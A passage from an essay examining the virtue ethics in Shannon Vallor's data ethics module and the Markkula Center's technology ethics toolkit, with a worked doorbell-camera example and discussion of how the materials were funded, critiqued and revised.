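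| Acknowledging one's moral strength | Intentional self-direction | Loose: it is mainly about nerve |
| Seeking the company of moral people | Moral habituation, relational understanding | Loose: good friends support good habits |

None of the habits is specifically about prudential judgment, although the case studies give students practice in it. The habits cover little of relational understanding, but the discussion of stakeholders in Part Three covers some of it. The more serious gap is in habituation, on which the other elements depend. Vallor recommends regular practice, and daily practice for self-reflection, but students write one answer about which habit they would like to cultivate, and the module ends soon afterward.

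The module contains neither the list of twelve technomoral virtues nor the word "technomoral". Its bibliography includes Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* but not Vallor's book, although the center's announcement, *Data Ethics Teaching Resource* (2018), introduced her as the book's author. Courage, honesty, justice and empathy appear only as ordinary words. Humility, the virtue she put first for data scientists when Kampfe interviewed her a year later, has no entry, though she teaches some of it by warning against hype about "big data". The module leaves students to propose their own virtues, which suits a short introduction. In Wellesley College's *An Exploration of the Technomoral Virtues*, however, computing students work through all twelve from Vallor's book as a foundation for the rest of their course.

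### Habits older than the book

The five habits probably predate the 2016 book rather than summarize it. The University of Hawaii's *How can software engineers act ethically?*, a course page adapted from the software module, lists the same five in almost the same words. The main difference is in an example of a stranger whose life is ruined by identity theft. In the software version the cause is a product released with security holes, and in the data version it is carelessly exposed data.

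The center's page for the revised software module dates from October 2015, and the original dates from 2013, according to the Online Ethics Center's *An Introduction to Software Engineering Ethics* (2013). Raicu said the revision added guidance for instructors and lengthened the bibliography but left the case studies unchanged, so the habits were very likely in the 2013 text. If they were, the published book can't have been their source, although the habits and the seven elements may both come from the same reading of Aristotle and others.

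### What students do with it, and whether it works

Some instructors do teach the virtue ethics. At Dickinson College in Pennsylvania, computer science seniors read the software module over two assignments. For the second, *RD15*, they define the three theories, say which appeals to them most, and discuss which of the five habits would be hardest to adopt. They then analyze Google Street View in small groups.

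*Shannon Vallor's introduction to Data Ethics*, from the New Zealand polytechnic WelTec, warmly recommends the data module and sets pages 2 to 14 as the minimum reading. A student who reads only those pages learns that ethics is about the good life and reads about Fred and Tamara, but doesn't reach virtue ethics (page 39) or the habits (page 54). Because the center invites instructors to use the module in part, where virtue ethics appears in the text matters a good deal.

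There appears to be no published study of whether the data module changes what students notice, how they reason or what they later do at work. *Integrating data science ethics into an undergraduate major* (2020) describes another set of portable teaching modules and does assess their effectiveness. Research on similar teaching gives little reason to assume success. Hoffmann and Cross (2021), in *Teaching Data Ethics*, reviewed about 300 works on ethics teaching in engineering and computer science and found concern that it does not reliably produce ethical graduates. They cite Erin Cech's survey at four universities, which suggested that engineering students may come to care less about public welfare during their training.

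Later work focused on virtue has tried other methods. In *The Socratic Dialogue as a Method for Virtue Ethics in AI*, Wilders, Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and Dobbe studied structured ethical discussion among staff who monitor transactions at a bank. They wanted to cultivate justice, care, honesty, responsibility, practical wisdom and fortitude, most of which are close to virtues on Vallor's list. People who discuss their own work with colleagues can act on their conclusions the next day, which a student filling in a worksheet usually can't. But a case study of one department can't establish that anyone's character changed permanently.

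### Whose job is it to fix the loan system?

Hoffmann and Cross also report growing resistance, from about 2000, to ethics teaching that relies on the "individualization of responsibility". Case studies often show one person facing a hard choice. Critics they cite call the extreme version "brinksmanship ethics", in which a heroic whistleblower takes a stand and students learn little about the workplace that made that stand necessary. The criticism is of the field in general, but it applies to some of what Vallor wrote in her module.

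Parts of the module deal with companies and laws. Vallor tells students that the largest technology companies now rival states in political influence, and that technology can distribute its benefits and burdens unjustly. In one of her stories, a violent man on parole buys data that leads him to his former wife, and Vallor points to the gaps in law and company policy that let him do it. She asks how a company as large as Facebook should divide responsibility for preventing harm. The last of her fourteen practices requires companies to reward ethical work, so that employees don't have to act against their own interests to do it.

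Vallor's exercises are narrower than her explanations. After students read about Fred and Tamara, she asks what the loan officer, the bank's managers and the software company's employees could have done to prevent the harm. She doesn't ask what lawmakers could have done, although she has already described the trade in personal data as poorly regulated. She says that incentives should change but doesn't explain how a junior analyst could get a reluctant employer to change them. She emphasizes individual conscience most in the passage on moral strength, where she tells readers that they can live very nearly as they should "if we simply have the will".

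Vallor's own view was more political than the exercises. In the interview with Kampfe, she said that the people whom data practices put at risk should arguably have the loudest voice in decisions about them. She wanted regulators to listen to those people and not only to paid lobbyists, and she welcomed public pressure on companies. The exercises may therefore be narrow because they were designed for data science classes with little time for politics.

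The dispute has continued in the debate about AI. In a fall 2025 essay, Dominic Burbidge argued that AI ethics should begin with the moral habits of programmers, and The New Atlantis' *Making Coders Moral Is Not a Good Enough Answer to AI Ethics* replied that this would not be enough. To teach both sides with Vallor's module, an instructor only has to add legislators and regulators to the list of people who might have helped Fred and Tamara.

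## How much virtue ethics is in the center's company toolkit, and what remained after Vallor left?

A student might spend a few hours on the data ethics module, but an engineer might use the company toolkit for years. In theory, this would provide the repeated practice that Vallor's virtue ethics needs. Vallor, Green and Raicu (2018) wrote *Ethics in Technology Practice* for designers, engineers and their employers. They intended the materials for workshops, preferably led by a technology ethicist who had taught in industry.

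The center released the toolkit in August 2018, free for noncommercial use. Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, paid for it. In Santa Clara University's *Ethics in Tech* (2018), Paula Goldman, who led the firm's Tech and Society Solutions Lab, called the grant "an experimental intervention with engineering talent" and said that the people writing code were among those best placed to influence future products. In 2017, Raicu had called in The Atlantic for better ethics training in Silicon Valley. In *A Practical New Resource for Tech Ethics*, Vallor, Raicu and Green present the toolkit as their response.

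The toolkit had ten parts: an introduction, an overview, a guide to the ethical lenses, the center's decision framework, a teaching guide, a set of seven tools, case studies, a sample design workflow, workshop slides and a list of best practices.

### Seven tools for a design team

The seven tools are the part meant for everyday work. Vallor, in *Ethical Toolkit*, illustrates each with an invented company.

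| Tool | What the team does | Vallor's example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical risk sweeping | Meets at set stages to look for possible harms, and keeps doing so even when it finds none | A maker of health wearables sweeps four times, from the first idea until after the product ships |
| Ethical pre-mortems and post-mortems | Imagines how a project could fail morally, or studies one that did, looking for small failures that add up | A games company learns that staff had foreseen the problems with a disastrous game, but poor communication between teams left them unsolved |
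| Expanding the ethical circle | Asks whose interests it has merely assumed, and consults those people | Designers of an app for autistic people discover that many of them don't want to be treated |
| Case-based analysis | Compares the project with earlier ones and decides which lessons carry over | Designers of a virtual assistant for executives study four earlier assistants |
| Remembering the ethical benefits of creative work | Asks what good the product does and what the team would sacrifice to do it right | A profitable company with cynical staff changes some policies before holding a meeting about its values |
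| Think about the terrible people | Imagines who would abuse the product and removes whatever would reward them | A maker of baby monitors shelves a tracking device for children's collars |
| Closing the loop | Gathers evidence of the product's effects after launch and makes someone responsible for acting on it | A company hears that attackers are using its product against an ethnic minority, and suspends the feature in that region |

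### A doorbell that recognizes faces

Suppose a company is designing a doorbell camera that recognizes faces, sends the visitor's name to the owner's phone and keeps a record of every visit. The designers have in mind an old woman with poor sight who wants to know whether the man outside is her nephew.

The designers had asked homeowners about privacy, but not people who walk past their homes, so to expand the ethical circle they have to talk to people who will never buy the doorbell. A postal worker tells them that cameras would record her at several hundred doors a day, and that her employer might ask for the records to time her round. A neighbor across a narrow hallway points out that the camera would film his children whenever they left home. The designers decide that the doorbell will recognize only people who have agreed, and will immediately delete every other face.

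Next the team thinks about the terrible people. A jealous husband could persuade his wife's friends to register their faces, then see from his office who visits her. A landlord could install the doorbell at a rented house and count the tenant's overnight guests. Vallor's questions lead the team to the features that would help such people, here the record of visits and the message to a distant phone. If the doorbell only announced the name through an indoor speaker, the old woman would still know that her nephew had come, but the husband could not use it to monitor visitors from his office.

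But parents could then no longer check from work that a child had got home safely, and that feature may be why people buy the doorbell. The tools help the team see this choice but don't settle it. Another team could list the same dangers, keep the record of visits and add a warning to the terms of service. A team's decision depends on how much its members care about the wife and whether their manager will give up the sales.

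### Habits or boxes to tick?

Vallor designed the tools to affect how much people notice and care. She wants companies to use them regularly, so that "with repetition and habit" engineers get better at ethical analysis and judgment. This is close to the moral habituation in her book, except that a team practices together, on a schedule its employer sets. Pre-mortems exercise the moral imagination, and expanding the ethical circle resembles the book's extension of moral concern.

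Vallor's reason for closing the loop comes from the same worry as technosocial opacity. She writes that a product that is ethical at launch may be unethical two years later, because society and the product's users have changed. She therefore asks teams to keep watching, as she does in the module.

The fullest account of virtue ethics is in *Ethical Lenses*, a guide by Vallor, Raicu and Green. The version the center revised in 2022 explains that no set of rules is ever complete, so people need good habits and practical wisdom to fill the gaps. It describes practical wisdom as a combination of noticing what matters morally, feeling an appropriate response and inventing an action that fits the situation. If honesty is a virtue in engineers, for instance, a company should find out which design habits encourage it and promote those.

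The virtue lens has eight questions, more than any other lens. Some are about whether the designers' habits are those of excellent designers, and whether they would want future technologists to copy them. A doorbell team might notice that it stores video mainly because it has always stored everything. Other questions are about the people who will use the product. A household that checks a screen before every greeting may get out of the habit of opening the door to strangers, an example of the moral deskilling that concerns Vallor. The guide's reading list also includes *Technology and the Virtues*, which the data ethics module left out.

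Some of Vallor's advice fits less well with the book. She says clear guidance will keep engineers from relying on their "own personal and divergent interpretations of ethics". A manager with two hundred engineers needs some consistency, but a person of practical wisdom sometimes sees that the usual procedure is wrong. Vallor also wants performance reviews to record who contributed usefully to a risk sweep. An engineer could then find a risk at every meeting to earn a bonus, whereas in the book Vallor hopes people will come to want a good life for its own sake. A defender of Aristotle could reply that children also start by behaving well for praise and learn to care later. That is fair, but it assumes the company praises the right things.

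Vallor, Green and Raicu insist that ethics is not a checklist, and the workshop slides in *Ethics in Tech Practice* repeat the warning. A hurried team can still list three trivial risks and go back to work. Vallor's best safeguard against this is to bring in outsiders. In her example of a wearables company, the project manager must ask people such as beta testers or critics, at one or more stages, what the team has missed. So the tools can train judgment if a company uses them often and lets outsiders challenge the answers, but otherwise they can easily become a checklist.

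### Who uses the toolkit, and who can act on it?

The authors tried some of the materials at X, a research company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By 2020, according to Green and colleagues, the center had run the materials at Google, X and several companies it had agreed not to name, one of which was extending them to 60,000 employees. fast.ai, which offers free courses in machine learning, included several of the tools in its teaching on data ethics. The center's *Additional Resources* also notes that engineering and computer science teachers were using materials written for companies.

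These reports show that people wanted the toolkit, but not that it changed any product. In the Markkula Center's *Helping Build Ethical Technology*, Green and Raicu describe growing demand and "a real impact", but don't say what the impact was or how anyone measured it. The secrecy agreements make it hard for outsiders to find out.

One objection to toolkits is that they give ethical work to people who lack the power to do it. *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, a study of 27 AI ethics toolkits, found little guidance in them on dealing with power inside organizations. A doorbell engineer may understand the postal worker's problem but be unable to fix it because a manager wants the sales.

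Vallor anticipates part of this, writing that "a company gets whatever its incentive structures and chains of responsibility reward", and that a company with a values statement and an ethics officer but no such structures has little more than "ethics vaporware". She asks leaders to decide who will oversee each tool and how to reward its use. In the story of the games company, the company learns from its post-mortem that team leaders had been rewarding careless choices and discouraging people from raising concerns. This goes well beyond the module's exercises and supplies some of what the book lacked, an account of how an institution can support good character.

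But in all seven of Vallor's stories, management wants to do better. No manager overrules a team, and the tools include no advice for an engineer whose manager does. An employer can take away any power the toolkit gives employees. The objection therefore succeeds against any claim that a toolkit could replace regulation or organized pressure from workers. It is weaker against using one in a company whose leaders have already decided to listen.

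The other objection concerns money. Omidyar made his fortune in the industry that the toolkit was meant to improve, and Accenture, which paid for the earlier data ethics module, also had business interests in technology. Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *eBay Founder Pierre Omidyar's Group Wants to Help Prevent the Next Facebook* describes the firm as having commissioned the work. Vallor had also begun consulting for Google a month before the release. A critic might expect such materials to flatter companies, and in places they appeal to a company's self-interest. The story of the virtual assistant, for example, ends when a planned team exercise saves the product from a public relations disaster at "modest cost".

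On the whole, though, the content is not especially friendly to business. Vallor attacks the economist Milton Friedman's view that companies owe the public nothing beyond obeying the law. The 2018 overview warns that technology is concentrating wealth and power in very few hands. The money seems more likely to have influenced whom the toolkit addresses. Goldman wanted to reach engineers, and a funder who thought the main problem was weak laws might instead have paid for a guide for legislators. Even this influence is uncertain, because Raicu had argued publicly for training technologists before the toolkit appeared.

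### The center's virtue lens is older than Vallor's work there

The center's decision framework had no virtue approach at first. In *Thinking Ethically* (winter 1988), Andre and Velasquez told readers to get the facts and then consider benefits and harms, rights, and justice. The next issue of the center's magazine, *Issues in Ethics*, carried an essay on character, *Ethics and Virtue* (1988), which argues that morality is more than applying rules and that communities shape people through the traits they encourage and the role models they offer.

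Virtue was part of the center's framework by 1996. In *Thinking Ethically*, Velasquez, Andre and colleagues added virtue and the common good, compared virtues to habits, and asked which course of action would develop them. Vallor arrived at Santa Clara seven years later, so she can't have introduced virtue to the center's method.

Vallor also left little visible trace on the center's framework. The current version, the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *A Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, does not list her among its ten primary contributors. Its examples of virtues are the nine from 1996 plus tolerance and love, neither of which is one of her twelve technomoral virtues. The list still omits humility, which she put first for data scientists.

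The framework also uses virtue differently. Users compare their options and ask, among other things, which one "leads me to act as the sort of person I want to be". The doorbell team could ask this about keeping or dropping the record of visits. The question would help less if the team had never thought of the jealous husband, and Vallor's tools are meant to help people notice him. The framework does tell users to look for possible harms and consult those affected, but it gives them less material for practicing this.

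The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Introduction to A Framework for Ethical Decision Making* leaves users to balance the lenses when they conflict. A virtue ethicist would say that this balancing takes practical wisdom. If so, users need virtue most where the framework stops giving instructions, although it presents virtue as only one lens among several. The company workshops also follow this arrangement. Participants learn the lenses and the tools, and the slides then offer the framework as a synthesis in which virtue is one of five questions.

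### What changed after 2020

The five lenses have since become six. The sixth, care ethics, starts from relationships and people's dependence on one another. It appears in the center's latest version of the framework, from November 2021. *Technology and Engineering Practice* (Vallor, Raicu and Green, 2022), the guide to the lenses, also has a section on care ethics. That revision was published two years after Vallor moved to Edinburgh. The workshop slides, which still list her Santa Clara post, have only the original five lenses. Other passages in the guide must also be later than 2018, because they cite an article from 2021 and discuss the "metaverse", the shared virtual world that some technology companies were then promoting.

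The new section covers care robots and, like Vallor's 2011 paper, discusses how they might replace or support human care. Care is one of Vallor's technomoral virtues, and some philosophers regard care ethics as a kind of virtue ethics. According to the guide, which keeps the two lenses separate, that classification overlooks the special importance care ethics gives to relationships.

Vallor, Raicu and Green updated *Overview of Ethics in Tech Practice* in May 2024, adding deepfakes, the data behind generative AI, the loss of jobs to machines and the possible dangers of an AI more intelligent than people. In 2018 they wrote that ethics includes cultivating one's character to become more "noble and excellent". The new version replaces this phrase with "morally wise and trustworthy", so it keeps moral self-cultivation but describes it in words closer to practical wisdom.

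The revision is milder about politics. It drops a passage in the 2018 text about critics' concern that technologists were acting as unelected rulers, partly by gaining control over the regulators meant to restrain them. The overview still warns about concentrated power and says that technical fixes can't replace political reform. The cut may only have been meant to shorten the list, but it gives a little more support to the view that toolkits neglect power.

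The center also continued to teach about character. In 2022 it held a Summer Institute in Technology Ethics, funded by Templeton World Charity Foundation, that drew on Vallor's character-based approach. The center lists guest faculty and a public evening program for the institute, along with case studies on subjects such as facial recognition at domestic violence centers. In July of that year it also held a technology ethics conference called "The Character of AI". These events are better evidence of Vallor's continuing influence than the virtue lens, because the center had a virtue lens before she came.

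Vallor's *The AI Mirror*, which the 2018 overview had announced as forthcoming, came out in 2024. She argues that AI systems trained on records of past human behavior reflect that past back at us, and so can't supply the wisdom we need to make a different future. As in her earlier book, she holds that people must cultivate this wisdom themselves. Vallor also took part in Digital Dignity Day in May 2025.

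On the center's website in 2026, the menu in *Ethics in Technology Practice* still includes nine of the company toolkit's ten original parts, leaving out only the teaching guide. The toolkit also appears in the center's *Technology/Internet Ethics Teaching Modules*, next to Vallor's introduction to cybersecurity ethics. The page with the seven tools is still dated June 2018. The tools have needed less updating than the overview because they consist mainly of questions, such as who would abuse a product, that apply to chatbots as well as doorbells.
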